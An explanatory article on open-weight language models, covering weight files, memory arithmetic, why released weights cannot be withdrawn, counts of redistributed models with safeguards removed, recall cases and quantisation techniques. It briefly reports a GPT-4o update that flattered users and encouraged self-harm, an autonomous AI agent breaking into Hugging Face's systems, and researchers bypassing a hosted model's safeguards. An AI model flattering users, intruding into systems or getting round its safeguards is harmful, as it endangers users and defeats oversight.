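# Why released model weights cannot be recalled, and how fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation change what a released model can do

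## What is published when a model's weights are released

An artificial intelligence model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Most prominent open-weight models are large language models, which read and write text and computer code. They include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The largest as of July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People who download such a model can run it on their own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also compress it, train it further, use its output to train other models, or run it with better software. A model may therefore be cheaper to run, more able or less restrained a year after its release than it was at first, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

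Models with released weights are usually better described as "open-weight" than as "open source", the term the press often uses, because most developers do not release their training data or training code (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Without these, outsiders cannot repeat the training, but they can still run the model and change it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the few things they need: the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units), a full account of the architecture (the arrangement of the computations), and enough code to run the model on any input.

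### The files

A single weight is one multiplier among billions and means nothing by itself. The model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, which it multiplies by a series of large tables of weights, called tensors. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a release containing 31,749,975,232 weights. The model has nearly three thousand building blocks that each hold 9,977,856 weights, in two tables of 2,688 by 1,856.

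Many developers publish their tensors in a simple file format called safetensors. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format has no place for a licence check or a connection back to the developer. Kimi K3's weights fill 96 of these files, most about 17 gigabytes (GB), and the whole release comes to 1.56 terabytes. The release also includes much smaller files containing settings, tokenizer code, instructions and a licence. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, with extra conditions that fall mainly on large businesses.

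### From weights to text

To run the model, inference software loads the tensors into memory. The tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for those two models. Each token number selects a row of weights from an initial table, and these rows pass through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b) that combine information from different parts of the text. A final table turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end.

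Whoever runs the model chooses how each token is picked; the method is not part of the weights. As Michaelov and colleagues note, software rarely takes the most probable token every time. It usually draws at random in some controlled way, and the method substantially affects the text. The weights stay fixed during use, so a model does not learn from its conversations unless somebody trains it again.

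### Pretraining and post-training

Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts every weight slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens, using 2.1 million hours of computation on NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is a poor assistant.

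Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts, as judged by human ratings or automatic checks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems in coding, mathematics and science to teach the gpt-oss models to reason in steps and to use tools such as a web browser. In the same stage, it trained them to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things.

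Models learn to refuse requests mostly in post-training and acquire factual knowledge mostly in pretraining. Developers find that knowledge hard to remove once a model has absorbed it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). That is one reason OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss pretraining data instead of relying on refusals alone.

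It is harder to tell whether a model's skills come from pretraining or post-training. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that post-training only teaches it which format to answer in. Their evidence was that about 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. But *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a finding that style stops improving after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving with more, so post-training does add more than style, at least in reasoning.

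Post-training cannot give a model every ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that saw only error-free mathematical solutions in pretraining and never learned to correct mistakes. Post-training did not teach it to do so, and even training all the weights failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining had.

Part of the dispute is over what it means for a model to "have" a skill. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, when the program may use the model. With a base model, a program could reach strong scores but might have to be gigabytes long. After post-training, it could be several orders of magnitude shorter. On this view, the base model already had the skill and post-training made it much easier to reach. That seems the best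 reading of the evidence so far, but *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models, including Google's Gemma 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer.

Both stages update the same tensors, so the model's refusals are not stored in a separate file that a user could delete or a developer could lock.

### Size and memory

In the simplest design, the model uses every weight to produce every token. Many of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. An expert is only a group of tensors, not a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) explains that the router in Kimi K3 scores 896 experts for each token, keeps the 16 with the highest scores and blends their outputs,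 while two further experts process every token. The model card for *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion weights in total and 104 billion active per token, under 4%. The next token may need different experts, so all of them normally have to stay readily accessible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an older model, Mixtral, which needs the computation of a model with 13 billion weights but the memory of one with 47 billion.

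The space that weights take up follows from a short formula:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly train and publish models at 16 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights then takes 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB. NVIDIA lists similar requirements for Llama 3.3 70B, with a minimum of 138 GB of graphics-chip memory at 16 bits and 69 GB at 8. Being a few gigabytes short can prevent a model from running. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a setup guide from the widely used inference program vLLM, covers a machine with four 32 GB cards, or 128 GB in all. The 16-bit weights do not fit, so the guide has the software convert them to 8 bits.

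The formula also works when a release stores weights at more than one precision. OpenAI stores the expert layers of gpt-oss-120b, 114.7 billion weights, at 4.25 bits each, which comes to 60.9 GB. If the remaining 2.1 billion weights take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, and the total matches the published file size of about 65 GB. The same model would need 234 GB if every weight were stored at 16 bits.

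Running a model takes somewhat more memory than storing it, because the software keeps intermediate results for each text it is processing. According to *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, these results can take up more memory than the weights when many people use the model at once.

### Open-weight and hosted models

The usual alternative to publishing weights is hosting. The user of a hosted model sends a request over the internet, the provider's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. Claude and ChatGPT work this way. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the altered weights stay on the provider's machines.

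This arrangement gives a provider several powers after launch, and all of them depend on the request passing through its servers.

| Power | What the provider of a hosted model does | What happens with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Checks each request before the model receives it, and each answer before the user does | Whoever runs the copy can leave the filter out |
| Log | Records requests, looks for patterns of abuse and investigates them | Requests need never leave the user's machine |
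| Ban | Verifies customers, limits their use and closes accounts | Running a file takes no account |
| Patch | Replaces the model, its instructions or its filters for everyone at once | The old file works as before unless its holder installs a new one |
| Withdraw | Stops serving the model | The copy keeps running |

Casper and colleagues give an example of the last two powers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI knew this beforehand and warned in the model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

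Moonshot AI compared Kimi K3 with hosted rivals on 80 programming tasks, some of them related to security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13, and a cybersecurity safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to refusals on ten. The rivals' scores therefore reflect their providers' safeguards as well as the models themselves, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it without equivalent safeguards.

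The control that providers keep over hosted models also has drawbacks for users. Michaelov and colleagues complain that providers add hidden instructions and undocumented filters, sometimes change models without announcing it, and retire old versions. On a test of identifying prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the work. A downloaded file does not change and the provider cannot withdraw it, so scientists can rerun an experiment on the same model.

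A developer still has some influence after publication. Every copy lacks whatever the developer left out of the pretraining data, and keeps its trained refusals until somebody trains them away. The licence still restrains users who obey the law. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a correction helps only the users who choose to adopt it. A company that serves an open-weight model from its own machines has every power in the table over its own customers, but none over anyone else's copy.

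### Capability, disposition and cost

People who ask whether a released model has become "more dangerous" or "better" may be asking about its capability, its disposition or its resource requirements. Capability is what someone can get the model to do with serious effort. Disposition is what it tends to do when simply asked. Resource requirements are the memory, chips, time and money needed to run it.

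A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, so a refusal is evidence of how the model tends to behave and doesn't establish what it can do. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss-120b as published, and then tested versions that its own staff had fine-tuned for harmful work in biology and hacking, as an attacker might.

The computing resources a model needs can change with little intended effect on the other two. NVIDIA's model card for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, an 8-bit version of a 16-bit model, reports about half the storage and memory and 1.5 times the speed on an H100. But capability depends partly on computing resources, because many models do better when allowed to write more before answering. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it states how much computation the model was allowed. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics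 competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high one, with the same weights.

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and any change in its capability or disposition is a side effect. Fine-tuning is used to change capability or disposition, and work on one can disturb the other. Distillation trains one model on another's output, which can transfer some of a large model's capability to a smaller one that costs less to run. Even when the weights stay the same, better inference software lowers the cost of running them, and code that gives the model tools and memory can let it do more.

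## How copies spread and why withdrawal fails

### From one repository to many copies

Developers usually publish weights through Hugging Face, a company whose website keeps each model in a repository (a folder with a public address and a record of changes). *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, and counts 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Nobody can work out the number of copies from that figure, because the same machine may download a file many times, and someone who downloads it once may pass it on to thousands of others.

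People usually run a model by entering its name in inference software, which downloads the files and saves them. The software can then use the saved copy without connecting to Hugging Face or the developer. Companies often also copy the files to an internal server so that their machines don't each have to download hundreds of gigabytes, and these private copies leave no public trace.

Some people also upload the files again, under another account or on another site. An unchanged copy, called a mirror, is exactly as good as the original. Anyone can confirm that a copy is unchanged by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of a file changes its checksum, so two files with the same checksum are, for practical purposes, identical.

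Some people convert a model's files before sharing them. A developer's 16-bit release suits data centres, but people with ordinary computers often prefer GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and settings into one file, usually at fewer bits per weight. A converted file has a different name, size and checksum from its source, so a search for exact copies will miss it. People who convert models commonly publish the same model in several file sizes, each of which others can download and share.

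Converted models then spread to other registries. The best known is Ollama, a program with its own library of models, where a single command downloads a model and starts it. Other copies circulate by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central server has to hold it. A torrent therefore has no hosting company to receive a removal order, but it works only while people with the pieces stay connected, and an unpopular one can die out. Pirate Face, a website that turns open models into torrents, exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down".

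When a developer deletes its repository, new users can no longer download the model from the official address, and software that fetches the files from there fails. Private copies, mirrors, conversions and torrents remain. Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can make a model much harder to get, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. They also note that derivatives often pass through several hands in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful one.

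### Measuring redistribution

The most detailed count of this copying covers only models whose trained safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the company 10a Labs, Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) looked for such models among the repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest missing safeguards and 12 that are more ambiguous, with Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and also collected everything published by 15 producers already known to be prolific. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates into categories.

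| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original model with its safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistribution of such a model | 8,164 |
| Merge of such a model with others | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |
| **All candidates** | **17,727** |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the study's main figure, an average of about 2.4 compressed redistributions per original, though the number varies a good deal. Other people had repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

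The people who remove models' safeguards are mostly different from those who redistribute the modified models. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one such model, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers were also redistributors. Redistribution was far more concentrated than production, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. The largest had published 2,905 of them, using a partly automated process and a public queue where anyone could request a conversion. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and seems to have included the modified ones incidentally.

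Garcia and colleagues argue that, because of this concentration, action against a few redistributors would affect more of the supply than action against producers. But the second-largest account, the source of 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after they had collected their data, and they report that copies of its models remain elsewhere. They do not say how many. Their data show how many copies were on offer at one time, but are weaker evidence of how many would remain after a serious attempt at removal. The original models would also still be available for somebody else to convert.

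Copies matter more when they are easy to run. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, the same researchers found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without safeguards, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Across all the applications, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This rise began before the sharpest growth in the supply of models, and Garcia and colleagues conclude that convenience drives use more than the number of models does. The timing fits, but programmers were building more AI applications of every sort in those years, which could account for part of the rise.

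The totals are rough. A keyword search misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the changes they made, and the study left out private repositories, direct downloads and the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee. GPT-5 classified each repository once and no person checked a sample, so the error rate is unknown. Collecting the full output of 15 prolific producers probably exaggerates their share. The study also counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so the same file offered by two accounts counts twice. That is the right count for someone trying to take a model down, but it means the 2.4 copies can include duplicates of the same model. The study doesn't compare these models with ordinary ones, which people also convert and repackage, so the ratio doesn't show whether models without safeguards spread unusually well.

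Other counts are similar. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that profiled 8,608 such models on Hugging Face. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models there carried such labels, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article by Stokel-Walker (2026) for the news site Transformer.

### Four attempts to take a model back

The first well-known case was the leak of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, and by the next day copies were on Hugging Face as well. Meta sent Hugging Face takedown requests on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror,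 and GitHub removed the program a day later. The GitHub notice is evidence that the weights were still available two weeks after the first takedown requests. Meta published its next version, Llama 2, openly that July.

Withdrawing a model quickly does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run the company's required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft could not have recalled those copies, whatever the test showed.

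In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models built to reproduce the likeness of real people, which users had been using to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice, which its users spent organising an archive, with a chat channel of several hundred members and software for uploading models in batches. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of the models. The reporter checked their list against Hugging Face and found over 5,000 of them there, most of them likenesses of women, under names that did not indicate what they were.

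About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one other site, and people were still uploading more. Some of the rest must also survive on private disks. That is a poor result for a recall. Still, the ban stopped casual visitors to Civitai from coming across these models, and an ordinary search of Hugging Face would not find them either.

In the most recent case, Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator with 4 billion weights, in six versions on 22 July 2026, then removed the main repository around the end of the month. A user who had already saved a copy put it back on Hugging Face (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*), with a note that the weights were unaltered and that the original licence allowed this. M-vdBerg doesn't say why Microsoft removed the repository. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, a separate repository, offers four of the versions repackaged for a popular image-making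 program, each at both 16 and 8 bits per weight. Hugging Face does not track downloads of M-vdBerg's copy, so its page doesn't show how many people have taken it.

Withdrawal did make the Mage-Flow copies harder to verify. M-vdBerg supplies checksums but left blank the line that should identify which revision of Microsoft's repository the files came from. The checksums let a downloader confirm that a file matches M-vdBerg's, but they don't rule out tampering, since someone who had put something harmful into the weights could supply checksums too. To confirm that the file matches Microsoft's, the downloader would need a checksum that someone else recorded before the original disappeared.

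### Withdrawing a hosted model

Providers of hosted models can withdraw a faulty version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, and on 28 April it began to reverse the update, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users did not have to do anything and could not have kept the faulty version.

A more drastic case came the following year. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, as it announced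 that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

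None of this would have worked if Anthropic had published the weights. It could have deleted its repository on 12 June, but anyone who had downloaded the model in the previous three days would still have had a copy, without the new classifier and with no obligation to install it. Anthropic also could not have offered the same weights to the public and to its partners with different safeguards, because members of the public could have run them without either set.

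Even a successful withdrawal may achieve little if other models can do the same thing. Anthropic tested several, including its own older models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company was defending its product, so it had an interest in this result. If the finding is right, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people without removing the ability that had caused the alarm. Withdrawing a hosted model also does not remove the text it has already produced, including any output that people have saved to train other models.

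### What the law and platforms can still control

A licence still applies after release, but it helps a developer stop copying only if its terms restrict copying. Meta had not allowed anyone to redistribute LLaMA, so it had grounds for the takedown notices it sent in 2023. Microsoft had much weaker grounds with Mage-Flow because it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. Microsoft's documentation described the model as for research only, and M-vdBerg repeats this on the mirror. M-vdBerg also promises to remove the mirror if a rights holder asks, but other hosts may not.

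A sound copyright claim works against Hugging Face, GitHub and companies that sell access to a model, because they can be contacted and have legal and commercial reasons to comply. The copyright holder can't send a claim to an unknown person who has a copy on their own disk.

Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But removing a model's safeguards does not prove that it was meant for any of these, and Stokel-Walker found the rule hard to make sense of in practice. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative whose creator had marketed it for offensive hacking. It left up other models from the same creator, as well as models that other people advertised for the same purpose. The company did not say why. Its enforcement matters more now that it has been bought by Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, because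 one company now has a large role in both distributing open models and supplying the hardware to run them.

Better enforcement would help only up to a point. If a platform removes models that advertise a forbidden purpose, uploaders can give them dull names, as the Civitai archivists did. A platform could also check each upload against a list of checksums of banned files, but this would catch only exact copies, and saving the same weights in a different format changes the checksum. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, makes a more modest case for removal. He accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but says that is different from handing the finished product to everyone. By that standard, taking models down from the largest sites is worthwhile even though copies survive, because getting one then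 takes some effort, which some people would not make.

Governments can do more than platforms, mainly before publication. The order against Anthropic was an export control, a legal restriction on transferring sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls it the first known US use of export control powers in this way. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled every route to the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious are the moment before release and the supply of advanced chips.

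American law also has limited reach over these models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which don't need Washington's permission to publish. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A ban could bind American websites, cloud companies and employers, which would reduce use in the United States considerably, but it would not affect servers in other countries and would have very little effect on laptops at home.

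A rule against publishing weights might also be unconstitutional in the US. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises that any licensing system include protections for speech however the courts rule.

Governments have some control over the largest models that they lack over smaller ones, because few private individuals have the equipment to run the largest ones. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on a 2-terabyte drive and would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model is much harder. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would take up 20 of these chips, and intermediate results need further space. Most people who use such a model will do so through a company that serves it from a data centre, and a government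 can find these companies and give them orders.

This control is only partial. Customers can rent chips by the hour and run any model they like, and the company that owns the chips may not know which one it is. Compression and better software reduce the hardware a model needs, so a copy that sits unused this year may run on a cheaper machine later. Most copying does not involve giant models anyway. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the repositories in their data held models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, the range that people can most easily run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

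### Expiry dates, remote switches and locked hardware

A developer cannot enforce a recall by building an expiry date into the release. Weights are only numbers, so the software that runs them has to check the date, and whoever holds the files also controls that software. They can delete the check, set the computer's clock back or load the weights into a different program. Making the software request permission from the developer's server before each use fails for the same reason. The holder can remove the request, or write a small program that always grants permission in place of the server.

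Training a model to refuse requests after a certain date does not reliably withdraw it, because the model learns the current date only from the text its software supplies, and anyone who holds a copy can supply a false date or none. Fine-tuning can also remove trained refusals.

Encrypting the weights and giving a key only to approved users protects the file in storage and in transit. But an ordinary chip must hold the decrypted weights in memory to multiply them, and at that point anyone with full control of the machine can copy them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is far slower than ordinary computation, which is a severe handicap for a model that performs billions of multiplications per token.

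What remains is to take control away from the machine's owner, by locking the weights to particular hardware. A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the chip's owner cannot read it.
2. The developer publishes the weights only in encrypted form.
3. To run the model, a chip sends the developer's server a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. Engineers call this remote attestation.
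4. If the server approves, it replies with a decryption key that only that chip can use.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the owner's other programs cannot read, and erases the key after a fixed time unless the server renews it.

To withdraw the model, the developer would stop renewing the keys. Parts of this scheme already exist. The H100, for instance, has a mode that supports attestation and protects the contents of its memory. But manufacturers designed such features mostly to let customers trust machines in other people's data centres. This scheme would have to protect the model from the machine's owner, who can open the case and take as long as they like.

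Hardware locking would also have to work on every chip. If one person extracted the weights from a single chip, the file would spread like any other. DVD encryption similarly failed to stop copying once programmers had worked out how to decrypt the discs. Hardware locking also could not restrict models that developers have already published unencrypted.

Even if the lock held, the result would in effect be a hosted model on the customer's premises, not an open-weight model in the usual sense. Users could inspect, compress or further train the weights only in ways the developer's approved software allowed. They would also depend on the developer's server, and would lose the model if the company closed. That could suit a hospital or a bank that wanted to keep its data in the building and didn't care about altering the model, but it would be much less useful to a researcher.

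### What permanence is good for

The properties that prevent a recall also protect legitimate users. Researchers can rerun old experiments on unchanged weights and study a model's internals without asking permission. Casper and colleagues, who are generally worried about irreversible release, give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose publication let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

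Faults in released models also stay in circulation, because someone holding an old copy may never hear of a correction. A model that never changes suits research, but it is a risk for a business that put it into a product and then forgot about it.

The value of not depending on a provider became clearer in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A service built on a downloaded model could have kept running. Governments often worry about which country a provider is in. Hugging Face (2026) argued in a spring review of open-source AI that running models on domestic hardware reduces reliance on foreign companies, and that open weights let public institutions fine-tune a model on local data under their own laws. Hugging Face makes its money from sharing models, so the argument also serves its business.

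In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models, which would have been a much wider problem given how many people download from the site. Staff first tried to reconstruct the attack using leading hosted models, but this meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

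Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running on its own servers. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company on a second benefit, that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence that only open weights can solve the problem, because a provider can give selected defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But those defenders still have to send their data to the provider, and they keep access only as long as the provider and its government allow. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 on 12 June, its security partners lost access along with everyone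 else, and a first group of American organisations regained it only after government approval on 26 June.

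## How quantisation makes a model smaller, and what it costs in ability

Quantisation is probably the most common change people make to released models. Among the models without safeguards that Garcia and colleagues counted, compressed copies outnumbered originals by more than two to one. Quantisation rounds each weight to fit in fewer bits, which takes very little computation compared with training. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3, took about 40 minutes to make on eight data-centre chips. But rounding introduces errors, and how much they reduce the model's ability depends on the number of bits, the rounding method, the model and the task.

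### Rounding to a grid

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, and four bits only 16. To use those few values well, quantisation software divides the weights into groups and gives each group a scale, s, which is the distance between neighbouring values on that group's grid. For each weight w, the software stores a small integer:

q = round(w ÷ s)

When the model runs, the inference software multiplies back, and uses s × q in place of w.

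Suppose a group of four weights is 0.12, −0.40, 0.31 and 0.05. A common 4-bit scheme uses the integers from −7 to 7. The weight with the largest absolute value, −0.40, should map to −7, so the scale s is 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.057.

| Original weight | w ÷ s | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| −0.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.400 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 5.43 | 5 | 0.286 | 0.024 |
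| 0.05 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.007 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.029 here. The restored group is a fair copy of the original.

If the −0.40 weight were −4.0 instead, the scale would have to grow tenfold, to 0.571, for the grid to reach it. After quantisation, the four weights would be 0, −4.0, 0.571 and 0. The grid reproduces the outlier exactly, but the larger scale it requires rounds two of the small weights to zero and nearly doubles the third.

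Small groups limit this damage. If a whole tensor of several million weights shared one scale, a single outlier would coarsen the grid for all of them, but in a group of 32 it affects only the other 31. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026), a thesis on the energy use of quantised models, gives 32 to 128 weights as the typical range. Groups cannot be much smaller because every scale needs storage too. A 16-bit scale for each group of 32 adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" weights take 4.5 bits each, or 4.125 with groups of 128. With groups of four, as in the example, they would take 8 bits each, and the file would be no smaller than an 8-bit one.

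Basta also describes a variant that stores an offset with each scale, so the grid need not centre on zero. The first example group runs from −0.40 to 0.31, so 16 evenly spaced values over that range would lie 0.047 apart instead of 0.057. The offset takes extra space and complicates the arithmetic, and the methods Basta tested omit it by default.

### Better ways to round

Plain rounding, or round-to-nearest, treats every weight as equally important. Most better methods start with calibration, which means running sample text through the model and recording the numbers that each weight multiplies, called activations. An error in a weight that usually multiplies numbers close to zero does little harm, and calibration shows which weights those are.

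GPTQ uses this information to make rounding errors cancel. Let W be a layer's original weights, Ŵ the rounded ones and X the recorded activations. Plain rounding minimises W − Ŵ, whereas GPTQ is designed to minimise (W − Ŵ)X, the error in the layer's output. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as rounding one column of weights at a time and using each column's error to adjust the columns not yet rounded.

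Suppose two weights are both 0.08, they always multiply equal activations, and the grid has steps of 0.057. Plain rounding takes both down to 0.057, for a combined error of 0.046. GPTQ also rounds the first down to 0.057, but it adds the missing 0.023 to the second before rounding it. This brings the second to 0.103, which rounds up to 0.114, and the combined error falls to 0.011.

Activation-aware weight quantisation, or AWQ, protects the weights that multiply the largest activations. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by some factor and divides the activations by the same factor, so their exact product is unchanged. On the same grid, doubling a weight of 0.08 gives 0.16, which rounds to 0.171. With the activation halved, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.086, so the error drops from 0.023 to 0.006. This only works while the enlarged weights don't increase the group's scale,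 so AWQ searches for the factors that give the least error on the calibration text.

SpQR removes the most damaging outliers from their groups, stores them at 16 bits along with their positions, and rounds the remaining weights in very small groups. If SpQR removed −4.0 from the group above, the largest remaining weight would be 0.31 and the step would fall from 0.571 to 0.044. The other three weights would then round to 0.133, 0.310 and 0.044. An outlier stored this way takes about 32 bits including its position, so setting aside one weight in a hundred adds roughly 0.3 bits to the average per weight. SpQR also rounds the scales, which reduces the extra storage its small groups need.

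People who run models at home mostly encounter quantisation through llama.cpp, the open-source inference program that introduced the GGUF format. One of its popular formats, Q4_K, stores each weight in 4 bits and arranges the weights in blocks of 256, with eight groups of 32 in each block. Each group also has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and each block has two 16-bit numbers for restoring the scales and offsets. The total is (256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16) ÷ 256 = 4.5 bits per weight.

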